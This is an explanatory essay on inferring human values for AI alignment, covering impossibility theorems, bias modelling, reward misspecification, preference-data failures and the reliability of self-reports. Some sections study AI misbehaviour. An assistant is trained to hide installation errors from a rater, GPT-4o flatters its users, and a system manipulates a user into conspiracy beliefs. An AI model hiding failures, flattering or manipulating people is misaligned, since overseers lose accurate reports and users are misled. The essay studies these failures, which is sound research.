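If a planner and reward function explain the person's behaviour π, running the planner on the reward function produces π, so the pair cannot be much simpler than π itself. The three extreme pairs are close to this minimum. The indifferent pair, for example, consists of π, an instruction to ignore the rewards, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the extreme pairs.

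A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need numbers like these for every bias, and perhaps for every person. It would also need a definition of bias, and judgements about what counts as one differ between cultures, within them, and sometimes within one person before and after hearing an argument. These details add information that π doesn't contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation.

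Simplicity also can't separate a realistic explanation from its mirror image, which costs only two minus signs.

However, a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person is the single character "0" and every alternative takes millions of characters. The lengths of the shortest programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but that translator can be arbitrarily long, and computer scientists have no agreed test of which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or finding the action with the highest reward. Designing a language to favour the correct explanation offers little practical help, because the designer would already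 need to know that explanation.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as π. Limiting the complexity of the reward function favours a reward of zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but admit a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

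People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be enough for a machine to judge what people want.

### Modelling known biases

One response is to tell the system about specific biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman build planners that can hold false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same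 person prefers to wait when both payments are far away. Some of the simulated people foresee such reversals and some don't. The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, given what the person did.

In one test, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, they take a longer route that avoids the temptation of passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

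To check this against human judgement, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of 7 percentage points. This is weak support, since the margin includes an even split. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the program initially assumes that people make fewer random errors. Evans and colleagues say researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

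Under this approach, we would look for choices the man makes in advance about watching his television series. Suppose he decides at noon whether to set a timer that will turn the television off at bedtime. If the pull affects only immediate options, the first explanation predicts that he will leave the television on 80 times in 100, and the second predicts 17, so his choices would distinguish the two. But even if he sets the timer on most days, he may value the episode more at night and less at noon, with no bias at either time. Calling the night-time choice a mistake requires the normative assumption that the preference he has in advance is his true one. Evans and colleagues make this assumption by treating discounting as part of the planner.

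A system that infers values from choices must also account for the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

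If an observer knows a person's bias, the bias can make that person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which someone moves near a hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

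Some errors disappear as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. It considers learners whose average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, and learners who gradually become noisily rational. For each of several inference methods, the paper proves either that the method works or that no guarantee is possible. The approach treats whatever practice leads a person towards as what they value, so it would not help with a temptation that never fades.

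### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to act as the planner and inferring the reward function along with it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that many tasks could help reveal one planner. But a planner that pursues the opposite of the true reward would explain every task equally well, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the program is given the true rewards for some tasks and learns the biases from those. In the other, the person is assumed to be close to rational, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to fit the observed behaviour.

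The researchers simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was fully rational, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting. Each was simulated with and without random errors. The program was given 8,000 grids and, in the version with known rewards, the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then computed the optimal plan for the reward function the program inferred, and measured how much of the available true reward that plan earned.

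| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the available reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row, with its score near zero, illustrates the theorem. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a random reward function would be expected to score about the same. Yet this version was the best at predicting demonstrators' behaviour. On new grids it predicted 72.4% of the fully rational demonstrator's moves, while no other version predicted more than 63.6%. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore poor evidence that a system has found the right values.

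Learning the planner improved the results, but the neural network was not very good at planning. When the researchers replaced it with exact calculation, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the fully rational demonstrator, compared with 86 to 89% with the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from using a learned planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Their full results complicate that conclusion, because the exact planner, which assumed perfect rationality, still recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward from the biased demonstrators without random errors. With some of the demonstrators that made random errors, it recovered only about 9%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality works when a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the program can then identify that square and stay there. Biases that only delay a person would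 therefore do little harm in this test. The man is a harder case under the second explanation, because he ends up with the worse option on most nights.

Each version also needs a normative assumption that the man might not satisfy. A program that started from a noisily rational planner would settle on the first explanation, because it fits his choices perfectly without adding a bias. The version with known rewards needs somebody to know what he wants in other situations. Filan points out that economists can partly solve this with lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. But people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the man's choices about lottery tickets may reveal little about how he chooses his bedtime.

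### How far a wrong planner misleads

An imperfect planner would be acceptable if small errors in it caused only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed mathematically, assuming unlimited data, that a system that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. But a system that assumes noisy rationality will still learn which policies are best if the person takes every action some of the time and, in each state, takes the best one most often. It will also rank all the other policies correctly if its only mistake is the value of β.

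This supports Shah's view, which he expressed to Filan. He had come to think noisy rationality a fairly reasonable model, though he still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as things people want. The guarantee does not cover the man under the second explanation, because he then takes the better option only 20 times in 100.

The observer must also get the discount factor and the effects of actions exactly right to be sure of learning the best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. At 0.5 the two are almost unrelated. The paper shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard planner can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true for small errors about what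 actions do. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had expected small errors in either to do little harm.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer cannot distinguish a reward function from a copy shaped with 0.91, because every bonus cancels at that discount factor. At the person's real discount factor, each visit to a state s leaves 0.01 × Φ(s) uncancelled. Nothing limits the size of Φ, so if Φ(s) is 1,000, each visit leaves an extra reward of 10, and original rewards between −1 and 1 would hardly matter. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

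Small errors in the observed behaviour also make it hard to determine someone's values. Two people with opposite but equally weak preferences both choose almost at random if those preferences are very weak, so their behaviour is nearly identical even though their reward functions are as far apart as possible.

These results concern guarantees across all possible reward functions, including ones nobody would seriously propose, such as the one with the bonus of 1,000, so they don't prove that inference from real behaviour usually fails. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions might restore some guarantees. But designers would have to be sure they had not also excluded the person's real values, and deciding what to exclude is a normative assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rules out a complete solution, on the grounds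 that researchers can never realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Values that constrain one another

A system that interpreted every choice correctly would still have to predict the values that choices never reveal, such as de Font-Reaulx's aversion to having a scorpion in his bedroom. He calls this the value generalisation problem. Statistics solve it in some areas. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard because it has data on many listeners with similar tastes. This works less well for circumstances specific to one person, and not at all for unprecedented events.

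His solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin shares this aversion, because a scorpion would threaten things that the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as health. For an outcome o that affects another outcome x, the Impact term in his formula for total value simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

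which is how much o changes the chance of x, multiplied by how much x matters. These links let a system estimate how a person would value something they have never considered.

They can also show that an explanation of behaviour is implausible. Suppose that the man values an alert day at work 5 more than a dull one, and believes that going to sleep on time raises the chance of an alert day from 0.5 to 0.9. Going to sleep on time is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to him. If sleep has no other value to him, he must value the episode itself at 3.39 under the first explanation, and at only 0.39 under the second. Someone who knew how much he enjoyed the series could say which figure was more likely.

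His choices still can't show which explanation is right. On a night before a day off, sleep loses that benefit. The gap in favour of the episode becomes 3.39 under the first explanation. Under the second, it is 0.39 plus the pull of 3.00, which is also 3.39. Both explanations therefore predict that he will watch the episode 97 times in 100.

The links between values don't eliminate the mirror image either. Reversing the sign of every outcome's worth in itself also reverses the sign of everything the formula derives from it, so the values fit together as well as before. De Font-Reaulx excludes the mirror image by assuming instrumental rationality, that people generally act in ways they expect to get them what they value. This normative assumption can fail in particular cases even if it is right in general. Mistakes about some values also lead to mistakes about the values inferred from them.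 A system that had mistaken the man's pull toward the next episode for a value might conclude that he would welcome a television that plays episodes automatically all night.

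## What goes wrong in training on preference data

Training makes the errors in preference data matter more. A reward model that overrates one response in a thousand can still predict people's comparisons very well. But a language model trained against it learns to produce whatever scores highest, whether the response is good or the reward model overrates it, so a rare error can become common behaviour.

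### Judging only what is visible

An assistant that searches the web or runs programs does much of its work out of sight, and even when there is a full record, raters may not have time to read it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what happened. They keep the noisy-rationality formula but replace an outcome's real value with the value the rater expects. If o is what the rater sees, B(s | o) the probability they then give to a sequence of events s, and G(s) the real value of that sequence, the rater's estimate is

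G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where the sum runs over all the sequences that could have happened. Standard training then favours whatever has the highest estimate.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs the driver. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, or it can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose that installing both is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver, exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped there. A rater who sees this log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values it at

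0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

The hidden failure is worse than the reported one, but it gets a much higher rating than the reported failure's −4. With β = 1, the rater would prefer the hidden failure 98% of the time. If the installation succeeds half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does | Real value, on average | Value to the rater, on average |
|---|---|---|
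| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Training therefore produces an assistant that hides errors. The rater would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% to prevent this. A rater who knew that the assistant always hid its failures would put the chance that high, and Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the system's policy would make no errors on average. Real raters don't know the policy, and it changes during training.

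Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to prove that it did the work. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a one-hour meeting describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have been used for planning. They assume unlimited comparisons and a log that always records the same events in the same way. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the partial view makes training prefer a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these two problems.

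Designers who knew what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. This sometimes works, but not always. For example, a successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so raters' comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gave a huge value to success with suppressed errors would fit the data, and a system using it would still hide its failures. In four simulated tests, standard training never produced the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it three times, but the researchers attribute one of those to luck.

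These were tiny tasks with simulated raters, but Lang and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments in which training led to deceptive behaviour because evaluators had partial information or too little time. Raters need to see more, perhaps including a simulation of each response's consequences, because better access to their evaluations would not have exposed the hidden error. Even a simulation would not cover values about things nobody can observe.

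### Pleasing the rater

A response can also earn a better rating by making the rater feel good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

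An extra signal can have this effect even if the main one stays accurate. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main one, the candid answer scores higher, 2 to 1.75. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.5 to 2.

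OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. In an A/B test, the company gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. According to a news report, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good A/B results persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI had asked the testers to concentrate on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The A/B test could not make up for this because it measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If users like flattery, they will rate a flattering model highly in both training and testing.

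The episode is good evidence that this failure can reach a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had made several changes at once. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Changing the person

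Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it may also reward a system for changing what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting a person's reward function depend on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change.

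In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If the system leaves him alone, it earns nothing. Over n steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

−100 + 100(n − 1)

which is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Nobody has to program it to manipulate people. Bob's reactions are part of the environment, and changing them raises the total.

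Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead.

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets an immediate response but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon will account for this loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

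Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's evaluations should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | The system does the same even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob's first objection no longer counts |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
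| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot aim at any better development, and may still change the person |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system can often do nothing at all |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system chooses clickbait |
| One version of the person that designers select | Designers must know which version is right, and serving it may still change the person |
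| Every possible version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing |

A system that relies on a person's initial evaluation gains nothing by changing how they evaluate things later, because it never uses the later evaluation. But achieving what the person initially wanted may itself change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system serving this ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he would come to hate it.

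They suggest that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it. A bad response then scores as well as a good one if it persuades the rater that it is good, which it can do through flattery, false authority or hidden information.

The man with the television series could face the same problem if he rated a system every morning. It could earn good ratings by helping him get to sleep, or by persuading him that being tired doesn't matter. If the persuasion worked, nobody could tell from his ratings which it had done.

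These results show which behaviour would score best, but training may not find it. A system trained to plan over five steps will not find influence that takes ten. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers have not yet widely used preferences over conversations with several turns. Some influence is also welcome, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob look desirable, so separating help from manipulation requires a normative assumption. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes making that judgement part of the design and regulating systems by how they affect the development of people's preferences.

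### Fitting raters to the model

The way people are asked for a preference can also affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate. Stated preferences also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put prices on them. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better model of how people answer, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit a given model.

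The main comparison was between two models of what people judge when they choose between short pieces of behaviour. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the piece that collected more reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the one with better decisions. For example, winning the lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but the regret model counts buying a ticket as a mistake whatever the result.

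The participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers could therefore check whether an algorithm recovered the scoring rules from these choices. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each path and taught others to calculate one of the two. For a third set, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the last saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

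| Intervention | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the figure for each path | Choices fitted better; learned rewards improved | Choices fitted better; learned rewards improved |
| Teach people to calculate it | Choices fitted better; learned rewards got worse | Choices fitted better; learned rewards improved |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | Choices fitted better; learned rewards improved | No better fit; learned rewards improved |
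| Change only the question | Choices fitted slightly better; learned rewards improved | No significant change in fit; learned rewards improved |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The researchers judged the learned rewards by how often they led to near-optimal behaviour, and ran no statistical test on the improvements. Showing people the figures is impossible in practice, because it requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Teaching people to calculate regret may have failed to carry over to a second game because it tired them.

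In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. The question shifted choices toward the regret model, but not significantly toward the model the researchers intended. Small changes in wording can affect people's choices, but designers can't yet predict how.

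In the game, most of these interventions improved the data. The scoring rules stayed the same, and the algorithm usually recovered them more accurately. But when people learned to calculate partial return, the learned rewards got worse even though people's choices matched the model more closely. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from partial returns.

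Outside the game, nobody has scoring rules to check against. The man might say that watching the episode has the better immediate outcome and that going to sleep reflects better decision-making. Both answers could be honest, so a designer who asks only one of the questions decides which part of his evaluation the system learns. The interventions can reduce the work of modelling raters, but part of the problem then becomes choosing which question to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking more than one, since the two kinds of judgement contain different information. They also cite studies in which raters who knew they were training a system overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

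### Who asks the question

Preference data can also mislead when every rater answers sincerely and sees everything. Developers often collect comparisons from the users who wrote the prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains why this makes it hard to tell what causes people to prefer a response. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, receive more technical answers, and are more likely to enjoy technical detail. Their expertise is a confounder because it influences both the response they see and how they judge it.

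Suppose experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 90% of the time and other users do so 20% of the time. If experts write 80% of the specialised questions, technical answers win

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

of those comparisons. This is correct for the people who currently ask such questions. But if the developers release a medical assistant to the public, and only 10% of its users are experts, technical answers would win only 27% of the time. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking would keep recommending them.

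Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that to predict how people would judge responses they haven't seen, developers must assume that the data contains no hidden confounders and that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing. Data from ordinary use is unlikely to meet either assumption. If questions about work nearly always receive formal answers, for example, the data can't show whether people would prefer informal ones. The effect of a feature may also depend on the task, since the best length for a summary is not the best length for a story.

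Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but experts and other users could still want different things. Developers would still need to record relevant facts about raters and deliberately vary one feature of a response at a time. The GPT-4o update shows why varying one feature matters, since a thumbs-up does not indicate whether the user liked the answer's content or the compliment that came with it. Comparing the same answer with and without the compliment could separate the two.

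### Whether preferences are the right target

These problems would exist even if satisfying preferences were the right goal for an AI system, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that it is the wrong goal. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as cruelty or generosity that both describe an action and evaluate it. A record that someone preferred one response leaves out the reason, so a system cannot infer from it whether the preference should still apply when circumstances change.

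Some values may also not fit on a single scale. A woman might be unable to decide whether she would rather be a teacher or an engineer. If she valued the two careers equally, an extra £100 a year for teaching would settle the matter. It probably wouldn't, so no pair of numbers describes her attitude. A reward model would still assign a number to each career, and a form that asked her to choose would record a preference she didn't have. The paper therefore limits reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

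The paper's other main objection is that theories of rational choice do not determine which preferences are acceptable, since someone can pursue a cruel aim with perfect consistency. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which may sometimes mean declining to do what its user currently prefers.

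Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers use the word "values". They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential works on training language models and other systems, and closely read the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The reviewers decided to check for a definition only after noticing how few papers had one. Their sample probably overstates the dominance of preferences, because the four starting papers are themselves about learning from human feedback or closely related to it. The review also shows only what researchers assume, and preferences could be a good measure of values even if most papers don't define values.

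The case for using preferences is stronger than this neglect suggests. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, a utility function can represent them, whatever the person's reasons for them. The person doesn't need to think in numbers, and can still care about cruelty and generosity. Economists have also used this approach very successfully. Relying on preferences leaves decisions with the person they affect, while a negotiated standard gives other people a say in how an assistant treats its own user. Someone would also still have to find out which standards people accept, probably by asking them to choose.

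A defender can add that several of the failures come from poor evidence about preferences. A rater who had seen the hidden error would have preferred the honest log, and better sampling would show that most of the public want plainer medical answers. This is a good reply to Lang and colleagues and to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, but it doesn't help with people whose preferences change, such as Derek, who could know everything about a poet's life and still want it before he starts and hate it once he is living it.

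## Asking people about their own evaluations

On most mornings, the man with the television series says he wishes he had slept. A system could collect this self-report and many others. Each question it asked would draw on a different mental process, and the system would have to make assumptions about that process before it could use the answer.

| Question | What his answer may draw on | What a system must assume |
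|---|---|---|
| During the episode: how much are you enjoying this, from 0 to 10? | A present feeling | A 7 tonight means the same as a 7 last week |
| The next morning: how was last night? | Memory, and how he feels now | His memory matches what the evening was like |
| How much did enjoyment and tiredness each count when you chose? | Memory of choosing, an inference from what he did, or a theory about himself | He can observe or reconstruct how he decides |
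| Why did you choose the episode? | The same sources, plus a sense of what sounds reasonable | The reason influenced his choice, or he at least endorses it |
| What should matter when you choose? | Reflection | He would give the same answer in another mood |

People make systematic errors in remembering and predicting their feelings, so even a sincere answer can be wrong. A system also has to assume that people mostly say what they mean, because speaking is a form of behaviour and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it.

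### How accurately people describe their choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can say how much each consideration counted when they chose. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table that compared them on nine features. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

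Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature and described their method. The method matters because the same weights can lead to different choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 1.0. Adding up the weighted scores gives

A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415

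B: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.425

so B wins narrowly. But people often use shortcuts. Someone who looks only at size picks A. Someone who counts both features equally picks B. Someone who keeps the weights but asks only which home is better on each feature, and not by how much, picks A by 0.75 to 0.20. People can also combine these shortcuts. The researchers worked out which weights and method best explained each person's 100 choices, then compared them with that person's report.

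| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have picked the right method about 17% of the time. The correlations were much higher than specialists expected. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average answer was 0.44, and only three people predicted one as high as 0.80.

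People might have got these results without any introspection, by working out from their choices what had mattered to them. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for describing the weights accurately. These observers managed an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers themselves. The choosers therefore knew something that their choices did not show. This may have been an awareness of how they were deciding, or background knowledge about themselves, such as a long-standing dislike of small homes. Morris and colleagues think background knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

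Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about self-reflection and insight. A system therefore could not find the reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Why a study of parents found less accuracy

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In one of their studies, 202 parents of high-school-aged children each made 14 choices among three imaginary schools. The schools differed on seven features, including graduation rate, average test scores and the share of students from minority groups. The parents then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature.

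To check these answers, the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each parent valued each of a feature's five possible levels. If Uⱼ is the list of those values for feature j, the feature's revealed weight is

100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ)

where the sum runs over all seven features. A feature has a large weight if moving from its worst level to its best makes a large difference to the parent.

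The correlation between stated and revealed weights averaged 0.54. It would have been below 1 even if the parents had known themselves perfectly, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. The researchers simulated parents who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, and the correlation was 0.77. In 16.41% of the choices, the stated weights predicted a different school from the revealed ones. In their other studies, which changed the sample or the features, this figure was between about 18% and 21%. Some of the disagreement must come from the rough estimates, so 16% overstates how often the parents misjudged themselves.

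The two research teams also calculated different kinds of correlation. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across the nine features, which is high if the person knows which features matter most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each feature across all the parents. The correlation for graduation rates, for example, is high only if the parents who claim to care unusually strongly about graduation rates really do.

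The correlation within each person can be very different from the correlation across people. Suppose one parent's choices reveal weights of 52, 30 and 18 for three features, another's reveal 48, 30 and 22, and each parent reports the other's weights. Each parent's own correlation is above 0.99, because both report the right order and nearly the right sizes. But across the two parents, the correlation for the most important feature is −1, because the parent whose choices give it more weight reports the lower weight.

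Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Cash and Oppenheimer assumed that every parent added up weighted scores, but only 40% of the people in the studies of homes and films did so. An accurate report from a parent who used a shortcut could therefore look like a mistake. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to remember and may have made their choices easier to report accurately, though the correlations stayed high without them. School choices may also involve motives that people prefer not to admit, such as concern about the share of minority students.

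Both studies can therefore be right. People seem to know roughly what matters to them in choices like these, but less about how they differ from other people. A personal assistant needs to learn those differences, because it could guess without asking that parents care about graduation rates.

Both studies also judge people's reports by how well they match their choices, which limits what the studies can show about values. Suppose the man says, "I would rather sleep, but I can't resist the next episode." If he is right, his report shows whether he values watching more than sleep or just can't resist it, which his 100 choices could not do. But neither study shows that people are accurate about this, because both explanations predict the same choices. Similarly, a parent whose stated and revealed weights differ may have misdescribed how they chose. Or they may have described what they value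 and then failed to choose accordingly, in which case a system should trust the report over the choices.

### Reasons that did not cause the choice

The best-known case against trusting self-reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). They argued that people are mostly unaware of what produces their choices, and that the explanations people give are theories they make up afterwards. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned its position.

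The shoppers did not know what had caused their choice, but they may have reported their evaluation accurately, since the pair on the right may really have seemed better to them. A system that recorded only this impression would learn something true, though useless for predicting what they would like elsewhere. If it recorded the reasons they gave, it might wrongly conclude that they cared about some detail of the fabric.

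Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, and then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only a minority of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that the face they had actually chosen did not have.

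That detail cannot have caused their choice, so people can give a sincere and specific reason that had nothing to do with why they chose. Within seconds, they had also lost track of which face they picked. But the experiment doesn't show that they had no preference when they chose, or that they disliked the face they ended up praising. The experiment is much stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations than against trusting the ratings they give while looking at a face.

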